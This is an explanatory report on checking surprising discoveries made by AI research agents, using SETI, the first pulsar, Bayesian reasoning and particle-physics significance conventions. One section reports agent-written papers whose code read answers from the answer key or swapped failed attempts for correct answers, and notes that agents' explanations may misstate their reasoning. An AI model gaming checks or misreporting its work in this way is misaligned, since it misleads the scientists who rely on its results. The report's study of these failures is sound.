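# Verifying Surprising Scientific Discoveries Reported by AI Systems

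## What verification is, and why AI-reported findings raise the question

In 1967, radio astronomers in Cambridge, England, recorded regular pulses from the sky that nothing then known could explain. The source turned out to be a pulsar, a kind of star nobody had observed before. Astronomers at the Parkes radio telescope in Australia puzzled for years over short bursts they named perytons, which turned out to come from microwave ovens on the site. Verification means finding out what such an oddity in the data is before anyone accepts it as a discovery.

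AI systems now search data, run analyses and write up the results with little human direction. Some of these results are surprising, and somebody has to decide whether to believe them. Most of the methods for deciding are older than AI, and radio astronomers have had more practice with them than almost anyone.

### Candidates, artefacts and two kinds of error

An anomaly is an observation that does not fit what scientists know about the object or the instrument. Most anomalies are dull, so a project that collects a lot of data needs a first filter to throw out the dullest. A candidate is an anomaly that has passed the filter but that nobody has yet confirmed or explained away. It is not necessarily strong evidence of a discovery. Astronomers use the Allen Telescope Array, a set of radio dishes in California, for SETI (the search for extraterrestrial intelligence). A signal there counted as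 a candidate if it exceeded a threshold power, avoided the frequencies of known interference and drifted in frequency over time, as a signal does when transmitter and telescope accelerate relative to each other. By that rule, the array recorded about 100 million candidates in eight years, according to *Machine Vision and Deep Learning for Classification of Radio SETI Signals* (2019).

An artefact is a false signal that comes from the instrument, its surroundings, the data or the analysis. The microwave ovens were a source in the surroundings. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), an account of a large experiment with AI agents, describes an artefact of the analysis. Some of the agents received thousands of rate-limit errors, which a server returns when it gets too many requests, and plotted them as a "collapse" of self-improvement in the models under study.

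In this report, verification means every check between noticing a candidate and accepting it. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) use the term more narrowly in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, to mean testing a hypothesis against theory or data. The wider sense is more useful here because many candidates are traced to a faulty instrument or a bug before there is any hypothesis worth testing.

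The checks can fail in two ways. A false positive is a candidate that someone reports as real but is not, such as the arsenic-based life forms that biologists announced and others could not reproduce. Cornelio and colleagues note that this episode wasted years of resources. A false negative is a real effect that scientists miss or dismiss. Dan Shechtman's discovery of quasicrystals, which are ordered but not periodic, nearly became one. In 1982 he saw a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which the accepted theorem ruled out for periodic crystals, and other scientists were hostile to the finding for several years. He won the Nobel Prize 29 years after the observation. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, suspect that a model trained on the literature of the time would have thrown the result away. That is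 a guess, but stricter filters do remove more true surprises along with the false ones.

A claim can be true even when the evidence for it is worthless, so verification has to include checking the evidence. In 1924 the astronomer Walter Sydney Adams announced that he had confirmed the gravitational redshift, the stretching of light as it climbs out of a gravitational field. The effect is real, but his measurements and assumptions were both flawed, and critics held the episode against Einstein's theory for decades.

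### From a candidate to an accepted discovery

The checks run roughly from quick, private ones to slow, public ones. The order varies by field, and when a finding fails a late check, researchers often start again from the first.

1. Check the instrument: the receiver, the sample, the data files, the code. When an AI agent did the analysis, the agent is part of the instrument.
2. Test ordinary explanations, by listing the dull causes that could produce the same observation and looking for the other traces each would leave.
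3. Compare with past data, to see whether the same pattern turns up where the supposed cause was absent.
4. Confirm independently, with another team and preferably another instrument or method.
5. Establish novelty. A finding can be perfectly true and already in the literature.
6. Announce it, with enough of the evidence for others to attack.
7. Accept it, which is to say that other scientists start to rely on it.

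Early checks can reject most candidate findings. The SETI project at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) has used the Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia to record narrowband signals, which occupy a very narrow range of radio frequencies, from the directions of more than 70,000 stars. Its software rejects any signal whose frequency does not drift, and any signal that appears in more than one direction in the sky, since a distant point source could not do that. Margot (2026), in *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches*, reports that automatic checks rejected 99.5 percent of about 100 million candidates. The remaining half a million or so needed visual inspection.

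The last stage, acceptance, differs in kind from the others because it is a judgement reached by a community rather than declared by a person or office. It also comes in degrees. A result may be good enough to justify more telescope time but not nearly good enough for a textbook. Publication is one of the weaker degrees. When a large collaboration repeated published psychology studies in 2015, only 36 percent gave statistically significant results again. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) cites this figure as a sign that checking had fallen behind before agents arrived. Cornelio and colleagues say that scientists look for converging evidence for a revolutionary finding, including sound data, independent replication and a fit with theory. Shechtman had the data years before he had the replication and the fit with theory.

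### What an AI research agent does

An AI research agent is an AI system that plans and carries out research steps itself. It is built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which has a goal and tools such as databases, scientific software and the ability to run code. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) offers a workable test, which is whether the system, rather than a person, selects the next action in at least one stage of the research. By this test, a chatbot that a scientist prompts at every step is not an agent.

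Ha (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, describes a current system that takes research from question to report. It drafts a task, generates ideas and plans experiments, then runs them as code in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. It gathers the results, builds baselines to compare them with, and runs ablations, which are repeats with one part removed to show what that part contributed. Then it analyses the results and writes the report. A controlling program manages many agents in parallel and holds each stage to a rubric, so agents also do much of the checking within the system. But people keep a larger role than the word "autonomous" suggests. Bisht and colleagues point out that in the best-known successes, human researchers specified the problem, supplied the data and set the criteria for success.

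Machine learning was helping scientists sift data long before this, mostly in a more limited role. *Using anomaly detection to search for technosignatures in Breakthrough Listen observations* (Pardo, Poznanski and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for technosignatures, observable evidence of technology built by extraterrestrial beings, in about 100 billion spectrograms (images of radio power by frequency and time). The telescopes had pointed alternately at a target star and away from it, so a first filter kept signals that seemed to appear only when the telescope was on target. About a million remained. The team ranked these using two scores, one for how quiet their part of the spectrum was and one for how steady the signal looked over time. People inspected about 20,000 spectrograms, some of them to test the method, and none remained a candidate. To keep the numbers manageable, the team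 had also discarded the noisiest 5 percent of its star-and-band combinations, which held 65 percent of the remaining candidates, and it acknowledged that this might have removed a loud but real source.

That software produced only a ranking, with no claim about what any signal was. The astronomers had fixed each step beforehand and could describe it. An agent chooses its steps as it goes and ends with a written claim and an argument for it. Its output looks like a colleague's work, and readers will be inclined to treat it that way.

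By late 2026, using AI systems to do research is ordinary practice in some fields. Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin (2026), in *AI-Research Agents in the Wild*, counted 139 public software repositories and 101 papers on AI-assisted research systems as of June. In October, OpenAI announced a project with the company PerturbAI and the institute Scripps Research on data from mouse brains. Scientists had disrupted 1,947 disease-linked genes and measured the effects across about 7.7 million cells, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026). A team of 1,946 AI agents went through the results in 32 minutes. They produced leads, and the proposed explanations still need laboratory tests.

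The experiment that Maier describes handed more of the work to AI agents. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another and founded a journal. The human operators chose topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research but contained far fewer new concepts. However, the scores behind the rigour claim came from two AI models reading the texts, and the agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory with a structured procedure for replication. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

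### Why an agent's findings are harder to check

The most obvious difficulty is quantity. According to *Symposium* (2026), which proposes a system for recording what AI agents do, a single agent can plausibly generate and test dozens or hundreds of hypotheses in a day. No laboratory can keep up with that by hand. Mo estimates how fast the problem could grow, using measurements by the research organisation METR of how long a task agents can complete. If that length keeps doubling every four to seven months while human capacity for checking stays the same, the gap between what agents produce and what people can check grows between 250-fold and 30,000-fold in five years. This estimate is weak because task length doesn't measure how many claims a task produces, but it is hard to dispute that the gap is growing.

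An agent's written account may also differ from what it did. In the agents' own journal, the editor (itself an agent) read the code behind three queued submissions and found that it didn't match the claims in any of them. In one, a program meant to verify answers read them from the answer key. In another, the model was meant to find certain functions for itself, but its prompt already contained them. In the third, a script replaced failed attempts with the right answer. Humans can do all of these things too, by accident or otherwise. A reader of the finished papers would have had little chance of noticing them. Mo cites an evaluation of two open-source AI scientist systems, which similarly found that faults such as favourable choices of test data were easy to overlook in the final paper, and that finding them required the code and the logs of the whole run.

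Those logs are often missing. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working systems and found that 83 percent released code, but only 38 percent released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. The sample is small and leans towards AI research, where sharing code is normal, so it probably overstates how often AI systems across all fields release these materials.

Mo concedes that humans cannot fully explain their reasoning either, but science works despite this because a human author can be questioned, has a reputation to lose and can be excluded for misconduct. An AI agent will answer questions, but its answers may not reflect how it reached the result, and it faces no consequences if they are wrong. Mo proposes making a named person responsible for verifying each contribution and having the software record everything the agent does as it works.

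This last difficulty seems less permanent than the other two. Software can keep a fuller record than a person can in a notebook. The 936 agents, for example, maintained a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files. Before their papers came out, 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory had openly corrected claims they had made. A checker who has a complete record may need to question the author less, but without one, an agent's finding is harder to verify than a stranger's.

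### Checking is now scarcer than hypotheses

Together, these points support a recurring claim in the recent literature that ideas have become easier to produce but not to test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) explains this using Karl Popper's view that science proceeds by conjecture and refutation. AI agents have made conjectures abundant, while refutations still depend on laboratories and institutions. The same essay acknowledges that scientists were never very short of ideas. But more plausible, worked-out ideas now arrive for each experiment that researchers can run.

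Checking is much scarcer in some fields than in others. In mathematics, a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, takes seconds. Bisht and colleagues estimate that for a new material, a quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for stability, while trying to make the material can take months and yield a result that itself needs interpreting. Zitnik (2026) writes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each biomedical test is slow, costly and only partly informative. Even mathematics has a version of the problem, because a proof may be correct without anyone understanding it. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, describes mathematicians organising to extract a readable proof from a formally verified one.

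A case from Google DeepMind's essay shows that the slow part of a discovery can be verifying it. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, had spent most of a decade with his team finding out how certain superbugs pass on their resistance to antibiotics. In 2024 he gave the problem to Co-Scientist, one of the company's agents, and within two days it returned five ranked explanations, the first of which matched his team's unpublished answer. Perhaps the tool could have saved years, as the essay suggests, but Penadés could recognise the top answer as correct because his laboratory had already done the experiments. Without them, he would have had five good hypotheses and would still have had to decide which to test first.

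### What SETI has in common with this, and what it lacks

For decades, SETI researchers have had too many candidate signals. All of UCLA's 100 million turned out to be of human origin, and no search anywhere has produced a confirmed detection. Pardo and colleagues observe that an alien transmission would, at best guess, resemble signals from human technology, which are also what contaminate the data. An AI agent's false findings pose a similar problem because they are written as fluently as its true ones. Public interest in SETI is also strong, and more than 40,000 volunteers have helped classify UCLA's most interesting signals. All of this gives SETI researchers good reason to think hard about what to check before they announce a detection.

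The comparison with SETI has limits. SETI is a small field. NASA awarded 11 grants for technosignature research between 1994 and 2024, by Margot's count, and habits that hold among a few teams may not carry over to everyone with access to an agent. Most SETI candidates come from radio telescopes, whereas agents work on anything from gene activity to the behaviour of language models. Astronomers also can't repeat a past observation. They can point at the same star again, but if the transmitter has fallen silent there is nothing left to record. An agent's analysis of stored data can be rerun if the code and data survive, so in this respect AI-reported findings should be easier to check than radio signals. Finally, SETI has no true detection to learn from, so its record is mostly a guide to rejecting candidates, and astronomers have to go back to the pulsar for an example of a strange signal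 that survived the checks.

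## How much evidence a surprising claim needs

Suppose an AI agent tests 10,000 hypotheses on a large dataset, and 10 of them are true. It reports every result with a p-value below 0.05, the usual standard in much of science, which a false hypothesis meets by chance one time in twenty. Its tests have a power of 0.8, so they detect a real effect four times in five. The agent will report 8 of the 10 true hypotheses and about 500 of the 9,990 false ones, so fewer than 2 percent of its findings will be true.

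Most of the agent's findings are false even though it has made no mistake. This is because most of the hypotheses it tested were false, and a result that chance produces one time in twenty is too weak as evidence to outweigh that.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the exact relation between a claim's starting plausibility and the evidence it needs. In its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

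The prior odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, before the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after the evidence.

Each of the agent's hypotheses has prior odds of 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. A significant result has a probability of 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.05 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 16. The posterior odds are 16 to 999, or about 1 to 62. If the hypothesis had been as likely true as false beforehand, the same result would have made it 94 percent likely.

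The physicist Louis Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, applies the rule to his own field. If an experiment seemed to show that energy is not conserved when protons collide in an accelerator, he would want extremely strong evidence, because his prior belief in that is very low. If neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light, he would think a hidden fault in the experiment more likely.

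The prior odds in the agent's case are known only because the example stipulates them. Real researchers have to estimate them, usually from how similar claims have fared. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) derives a simple version in which, after n ordinary cases and no exceptions, the probability of an exception is 1/(n+2). This shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero. When there is no relevant record, *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (2021) describes a way to work backwards. The analyst calculates how sceptical a reader would have to be to remain unconvinced by the finding, then asks whether the finding is strong enough to conflict with that much scepticism. The method lends support to a proposal to lower the significance threshold for new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005. With the same power, that would cut the agent's false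 findings from about 500 to about 50, and 14 percent of its findings would be true.

### Hume, Sagan and their critics

This reasoning is older than its use in physics. In *Of Miracles* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". He argued that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous. If someone told him that a dead man had come back to life, he would ask whether that was more probable than the witness lying or being mistaken.

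In terms of Bayes' rule, Hume was weighing the prior probability of the event against the rate of false reports. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* adds that the relevant rate is how likely this witness was to make this particular claim in error, rather than how often witnesses are wrong in general. This matters for AI agents because an agent told to look for a link between two things is much more likely than a chance bystander to report that link when it isn't there.

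*Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (Deming, 2016) traces the saying in its title from Hume through the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace to the astronomer Carl Sagan. Sagan popularised it in 1979 while discussing levitation, alien visits and the idea that razor blades stay sharp inside pyramids. In a less-quoted part of the same passage, he also said that scientists should pursue extraordinary claims.

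Deming mainly objects that Sagan never defined "extraordinary", so anyone can apply the word to an idea they dislike. When geologists proposed in 2007 that a comet or asteroid had caused a sudden cooling about 12,900 years ago, critics called the claim extraordinary, although Deming considers the physical evidence for it significant. He argues that using the saying this way protects orthodoxy and holds back new work. He would reserve "extraordinary" for claims directly contradicted by a huge number of observations, such as the claim that a piece of lead can hang unsupported in the air, and would require no special evidence for a claim that is merely new.

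Deming's complaint is fair, but his definition of "extraordinary" is too narrow. Hume himself discusses an Indian prince who refused to believe in frost. The prince had never been anywhere cold, so frost did not contradict his experience, but Hume still thought he needed very strong testimony to believe in it. Similarly, perhaps no earlier observation contradicts any of the agent's 10,000 hypotheses. None would then be extraordinary by Deming's definition, yet 98 percent of the ones it reports are false. A more useful definition of "extraordinary" is "having a low prior probability". People will still disagree about the prior, but they can at least express their disagreement in numbers.

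### P-values and five sigma

A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the observed data if there is no real effect. People often mistake it for the probability that there is no effect. Junk and Lyons (2020), in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results*, illustrate the difference by noting that perhaps half of all murderers eat toast for breakfast, but very few people who eat toast for breakfast are murderers. In the agent's case, 5 percent of the false hypotheses pass the test, but 98 percent of the hypotheses that pass are false.

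Particle physicists usually convert p-values into standard deviations, or sigma. By convention they claim a discovery only at five sigma, a p-value of about one in 3.5 million. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) traces the convention to a 1968 survey by Arthur Rosenfeld. At the time, physicists looked for new particles as bumps in histograms, and Rosenfeld estimated that the field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Chance alone would then yield hundreds of three-sigma bumps and several four-sigma bumps every year, but a five-sigma bump only about once in 35 years. He also noticed that physicists could inflate a weak bump by choosing what to plot.

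In another story from that period, a program hid an experimenter's real histogram among a hundred simulated ones that contained no signal. The first physicist to try it picked two of the simulated histograms as significant and dismissed the rest, including his own.

Bumps in particle physics data still appear and then disappear. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) describes one that appeared at the same mass in both of the large general-purpose experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, at 3.9 and 3.4 sigma. It disappeared when the experiments collected more data.

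Five sigma began as a rough allowance for extensive searching, and it suits some claims better than others. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) says that many physicists don't know this history and may apply the rule without much thought. Lyons suggested a sliding scale. He would accept three sigma for a process that established theory predicted, but would ask for five for the Higgs boson, seven for supersymmetry (a speculative family of extra particles) and more than eight for neutrinos that travel faster than light. He offered the numbers to start a discussion, and the field has kept its single threshold. Junk and Lyons add that such a high bar makes less sense in medicine, where patients may die while doctors wait for more data.

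### The look-elsewhere effect

The look-elsewhere effect is the rise in chance findings that comes from searching in many places or ways. Physicists who scan a range of masses for a bump therefore quote two p-values. The local p-value is the probability of a fluctuation that large at the mass where the bump appeared, and the global p-value is the probability of one that large anywhere in the range. When one of the CERN experiments found the Higgs boson, the local significance was 5.9 sigma and the global significance was 5.1, because searching the whole range made a fluctuation of that size about 100 times more likely.

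The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, is to multiply the smallest p-value by the number of tests. Equivalently, an agent running 10,000 tests can divide its threshold of 0.05 by 10,000 and report only results with p below 0.000005. Only about one project in twenty should then report a chance finding.

This protection greatly reduces sensitivity. In a simple test with the same amount of data, the power would fall from 80 percent to 3 or 4 percent, and the agent would probably miss all ten true effects. It would need about four times as much data to restore the power. The correction is also stricter than necessary when tests overlap. Tests at two neighbouring masses give nearly the same result, so a scan effectively contains only about as many separate tests as there are signal widths in the range.

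Geneticists, who may test millions of DNA variants at once, often control the false discovery rate instead, the share of reported findings that are false. They usually rank the N p-values from smallest to largest and compare the one at rank k with k/N times the rate they will tolerate. They then accept every result down to the last one that falls below its limit. If the agent tolerated a rate of 5 percent and kept its power at 0.8, its p-value threshold would be about 0.00004, and it would average 0.4 false findings and 8 true ones. That is good enough for deciding what to follow up, but a scientist about to announce a single discovery wants to avoid any false finding.

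All of these corrections depend on knowing how large the search was, and Grosso and colleagues show that the answer depends on who is counting. A student may count only the masses in one analysis, while the head of the experiment would count every analysis the collaboration runs, so a three-sigma bump that excites the student can be routine to the head. Grosso and colleagues recommend stating which definition of "elsewhere" was used to calculate any global p-value. Checking repeatedly as data accumulate also raises the chance of a fluke, though only slightly when the threshold is five sigma.

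Machine learning makes the size of the search harder to define. A flexible model that looks for anything unusual may search as widely as a whole programme of targeted searches, and nobody has a general correction for this that takes little computation. The reliable method is to run the full analysis many times on simulated data with no signal and count how often it finds something just as striking. This takes a lot of computation if the model needs retraining every time. Grosso and colleagues therefore regard anomaly detection as a screening tool that suggests what to look for, to be followed by a targeted test on independent data to check whether it is there.

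### What no threshold removes

So far we have assumed that only chance produces false findings. Suppose now that 1 run in 1,000 has an unnoticed fault, such as a mislabelled file or a bug, that mimics a strong signal. If the agent has enough data to keep its power at 0.8 throughout, its findings would be roughly as follows.

| Threshold for p | True findings | False, by chance | False, from faults | Share true |
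|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8 | 500 | 10 | 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 8 | 50 | 10 | 12% |
| 0.000005 (corrected for 10,000 tests) | 8 | 0.05 | 10 | 44% |
| 0.0000003 (five sigma) | 8 | 0.003 | 10 | 44% |

Stricter thresholds help a lot at first, but they eventually stop helping because the 10 faulty results look as strong as the true ones. Any threshold strict enough to remove the faulty results would also remove the true ones.

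If a fault produces a strong signal in 1 run in 1,000, then a false hypothesis yields such a signal at least that often. The likelihood ratio therefore cannot exceed 1,000, however small the p-value. By Bayes' rule, a claim that started at a million to one against would still be at least a thousand to one against. Only a lower fault rate, or a second check that catches the faults, can raise the limit on the likelihood ratio.

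The psychologist Daryl Bem's nine studies of precognition, the supposed ability to sense future events, show why this limit matters. *Replications in Comparative Cognition* argues that a just-significant result should barely move anyone who starts with a very low belief. That is right for one study, but nine independent, faultless studies with a likelihood ratio of 16 each would together multiply the odds by about 69 billion, enough to overwhelm almost any scepticism. Readers could still reasonably remain unconvinced, because nine studies by one researcher can share a flaw, and a shared flaw is far more likely than precognition.

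Junk and Lyons point out that in physics, five sigma effectively rules out chance, but an error that physicists have not allowed for can produce a false discovery at any significance. Even an error they have allowed for can greatly exaggerate the significance if they underestimate it. Lyons calculates that where such errors dominate, underestimating them by a factor of two turns a true 2.5 sigma into an apparent five and makes the p-value about 20,000 times too small. He describes a test from his colleague Bob Cousins, which is to work out how much larger the errors would have to be to bring the result down to five sigma, and then ask whether errors of that size are plausible. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) suggests that, once physicists have corrected for the look-elsewhere effect, such errors become a bigger worry than chance well before five sigma, probably nearer three.

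Learning systems can introduce their own errors. In *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) warn that a classifier may separate signal from background very well by exploiting quirks of the detector. Statistics based on its scores would then be wrong, even though the scores looked excellent.

In *The Robots are Coming*, the astronomer Steve Croft (2026) compares candidates that survive a search to a stone stuck in the tread of a shoe. The stone is no more interesting than the millions of others on the driveway. It just happened to fit the gaps. Croft works on Breakthrough Listen, the largest SETI programme to date, whose biggest searches pick up hundreds of millions of signals from human technology. A filter that let through only one in ten million of them would still pass 30 out of 300 million. A signal's survival is therefore not strong evidence, even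 though few survive, because some of the interference was bound to meet the filter's criteria.

Statistics can therefore guard against chance, but guarding against artefacts requires checking the instrument, the code and the surroundings, even when the p-value is small.

### Analyses that nobody sees

Corrections for multiple tests also fail if nobody knows how many tests were run. A person who tries twenty analyses and reports the best one is misleading the reader, perhaps without meaning to. If the twenty analyses were independent and there was no real effect, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 64 percent. An AI agent can try twenty analyses in minutes and may report only one.

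In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same American health survey and told them to use only defensible methods. They instructed one agent to show that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to show no link. The agents could vary whom to include, what to adjust for and how to construct the outcome. The first found a link (p = 0.0006) and the second found none (p = 0.855). Because the agents had instructions to reach a particular conclusion, the experiment doesn't measure how often agents do this unprompted. It does show that defensible methods can produce opposite results, so a p-value of 0.0006 can mean very little if the reader can't see the other analyses. Fa and Culjak want agents to look for ways to break their own claims, and they treat the absence of such attempts as a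 gap in the evidence.

Preregistration is one way scientists already address the human version of the problem. Researchers publish their hypothesis, the data they will use and their method of analysis before they see the results, so readers can tell which tests were planned and which were added afterwards. An AI agent's plan has to come with a complete log, because the agent could easily register thousands of plans and draw attention to the one that worked.

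Blind analysis hides the result from the researchers until they have fixed every choice that could affect it. Junk and Lyons describe a Stanford experiment that appeared in 1981 to have found free quarks, particles that theorists believe exist only inside larger ones. Of its 39 measurements of electric charge on small metal balls, 14 gave the fractional values that free quarks would have. But the experimenters had been deciding which runs to keep and which corrections to apply while looking at the charges. The physicist Luis Alvarez suggested that the computer add a secret random number to each charge and subtract it only after they made those decisions. The experiment published no further results.

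An agent's operators should be able to blind it easily by withholding the files. This works less well with old public data, because the model may have been trained on papers that describe the results.

Held-out data are data that researchers set aside at the start. They or their agent can explore the rest freely, then fix one analysis and run it once on the held-out data. This suits surprising findings particularly well, because researchers can't preregister an analysis of something they didn't expect to find. However, the protection weakens each time an agent sees the held-out result and revises its analysis, because it is then searching that data too. Held-out data also don't help much against artefacts. If the whole dataset came from one faulty detector, the held-out part has the same fault, and the false signal will appear there too.

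### When the prior is too low

A sceptic can also be wrong. If someone gives a claim a prior probability of zero, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever the evidence. *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* (2023) considers the equivalent case of a believer whose prior odds for alien life are infinite, and finds that even an enormous amount of data showing nothing could not change that person's mind. A very low prior, even if it isn't zero, can still delay acceptance of a true discovery for years, as happened with quasicrystals. This is the serious form of Deming's worry about orthodoxy, and Bayes' rule doesn't guard against it, because the calculation works the same way whether or not the prior is reasonable.

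The agent's example has the same problem. A scientist who knows that 98 percent of its findings at the 0.05 threshold are false might sensibly ignore them all, but would then lose eight real effects. Treating the low prior as a reason to check more would be better. The list to check has shrunk from 10,000 to about 500, and about one in 63 is true instead of one in 1,000. Whether the findings are worth following up depends on the cost of the next test and the value of a true finding.

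*Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) points out that someone who argues that an odd object might be alien technology may mean that it almost certainly is, or only that scientists had set the probability too low. The second claim needs much less evidence, and it can be worth making even if the object turns out to be natural. The paper gives an example from its author, who had put the probability that an earlier technological species once lived on Earth very close to zero, assuming that such a species would have left obvious traces. The author later raised that estimate, though it remained low.

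Hume's Indian prince reasoned well from what he knew but was wrong about frost. More testimony could have corrected him if he was willing to hear it. Similarly, the astronomers who recorded the first pulsar had a signal that fitted nothing they knew, and they would have dismissed it if they had been certain in advance that anything so regular must be interference.

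## Testing the ordinary explanations: the first pulsar and the perytons

Astronomers in Cambridge in 1967 and at Parkes in 2015 investigated strange signals by listing possible causes, working out what they should see from each, and making observations to tell them apart. No ordinary cause explained the Cambridge signal, but one did explain the signal at Parkes.

### Scruff on the charts

A new radio telescope started work outside Cambridge in July 1967. Antony Hewish had designed it to find quasars, using about 2,000 small aerials wired together across a field. Quasars are compact, very distant radio sources that twinkle when their radio waves pass through the gas streaming out from the Sun. His graduate student Jocelyn Bell ran the telescope and read its output by eye, at 96 feet of paper chart a day. In *Little Green Men, White Dwarfs or Pulsars?*, published under her married name, Bell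 Burnell (1977) explains that the group chose not to computerise the work at first because a person could tell signals of different character apart, and it was difficult to program a computer to do so.

On 6 August she noticed some "scruff" on the chart that looked neither like a twinkling quasar nor quite like interference. *The SETI Episode in the 1967 Discovery of Pulsars* (Penny, 2013) reconstructs what happened next from letters, papers and recollections, and some of its dates are approximate.

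By late August Bell had realised that the scruff came back at the same sidereal time, which is time measured by the stars rather than the Sun. Because the Earth orbits the Sun as it spins, a star returns to the same place in the sky every 23 hours, 56 minutes and 4 seconds. Interference from factories or traffic follows the 24-hour day. The difference adds up to about two hours a month, so a few weeks of charts were enough to make most human activity an unlikely cause. Other astronomers were still a possible source, because they also work by sidereal time.

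One piece of evidence suggested that the source was not a star, because its position seemed to change. In his Nobel lecture, *Pulsars and High Density Physics*, Hewish (1974) recalls apparent shifts of up to 90 seconds of right ascension, the east-west coordinate on the sky, which astronomers measure in units of time. Months later, once he knew more about the signal, he went back to the old charts and found that the position had been constant. Changes in the source's strength had made it appear to move. If the group had trusted the first measurement, they might have attributed the scruff to interference and moved on.

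Bell needed a faster chart recorder to see the signal in detail, but it was in use for other work until about the start of November. The source then faded, and for weeks she recorded only receiver noise. One day she skipped the fast recording to attend a lecture, and the scruff appeared on that day's routine chart. On 28 November she finally recorded the signal, a series of evenly spaced pulses about 1.3 seconds apart.

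Hewish had suspected a flare star, a small star that brightens suddenly and irregularly. The even spacing of the pulses ruled out both a flare star and a twinkling quasar, and the pulses were far too fast for anything the size of an ordinary star. Their regularity also made a human source look more likely, and Hewish's first reaction was that somebody must be making them.

### Ruling out people

On 29 November Hewish began asking colleagues at other observatories whether they were running equipment that could cause interference at that sidereal time. Astronomers were the one group of people whose activity could have kept to sidereal time, and his enquiries found no source among them.

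The group also considered radar echoes from the Moon, satellites in peculiar orbits, space probes and a large corrugated metal building just south of the telescope. A transmitter or reflector inside the solar system would show parallax, a shift against the background stars as the Earth moved along its orbit. The discovery paper, *Observation of a Rapidly Pulsating Radio Source* (Hewish, Bell and colleagues, 1968), reports no shift larger than about a fifteenth of the width of the full Moon. The source was therefore more than 1,000 times as far away as the Sun, and no space probe had gone nearly that far.

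A fault in the telescope would have explained the observations equally well. In December two members of the group, Paul Scott and Robin Collins, ruled this out by detecting the pulses with a second aerial that had its own receivers.

A third member, John Pilkington, found that each pulse occupied only a narrow band of frequencies at any moment, and that the band swept downwards. Astronomers had not seen a natural source do this, but military radars produced such sweeps. The group checked the sweep with two receivers tuned one megahertz apart, and the pulses reached the lower frequency about 0.2 seconds later. They also fed an artificial sweeping signal from a generator through the same equipment to see what trace a known sweep would leave.

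Their colleague Peter Scheuer supplied a natural explanation for the sweep. Free electrons in the thin gas between the stars slow radio waves slightly, low frequencies more than high ones. Because of this effect, called dispersion, a pulse that leaves its source at all frequencies at once arrives as a sweep from high frequencies to low. Irregularities in the same gas would make the source twinkle, which accounted for the long periods when Bell had recorded nothing. The sweep was therefore no longer evidence for a radar, and its size gave a rough distance of 65 parsecs, or about 210 light years, well inside our galaxy.

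### Looking for a planet

By this time some of the group had begun to consider whether the signal came from intelligent beings. At any one frequency a pulse lasted about 16 milliseconds. A source cannot switch on and off faster than light can cross it, so this one could be at most 4,800 kilometres wide, smaller than the Earth. Students had nicknamed the source LGM, for "little green men", in September. In early December Hewish mentioned the signal over lunch to the geophysicist Edward Bullard, who told him that if it was narrow in frequency it probably came from intelligent beings. Hewish later said he had to take the idea seriously because Bullard did.

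Hewish could test the idea. Intelligent beings would presumably live on a planet orbiting a star. The pulses would arrive closer together while the planet moved towards the Earth and further apart while it moved away, a change known as the Doppler shift. For a planet moving as fast as ours, the interval between pulses would vary by up to one part in 10,000 either way.

From 11 December he timed the pulses every day against a broadcast time signal. Each reading was accurate to only about a tenth of a second, but the source emitted more than 64,000 pulses a day, so a small error in his value for the interval soon added up to a measurable difference. The interval changed by exactly the amount expected from the Earth's motion round the Sun, with no remaining variation to suggest that the source was also in orbit.

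This null result is stronger than most because Hewish's timings had detected the Earth's orbit, so they could have detected a similar orbit by another planet. The timings also gave an independent estimate of the source's position in the sky, which agreed with the direct measurement.

On the evening of 21 December, Bell was analysing a recording of a different part of the sky when she saw more scruff. Earlier charts showed it in the same place. She went to the observatory in the small hours, when the source would pass overhead, and found that the cold had reduced the telescope's sensitivity. She flicked switches and breathed on the equipment until it worked properly for five minutes, just as the source was passing over. This source pulsed every 1.2 seconds. She found two more in January. Two alien civilisations were unlikely to be signalling to the Earth at the same time and on the same improbable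 frequency, so the second source was strong evidence that the signals were not messages.

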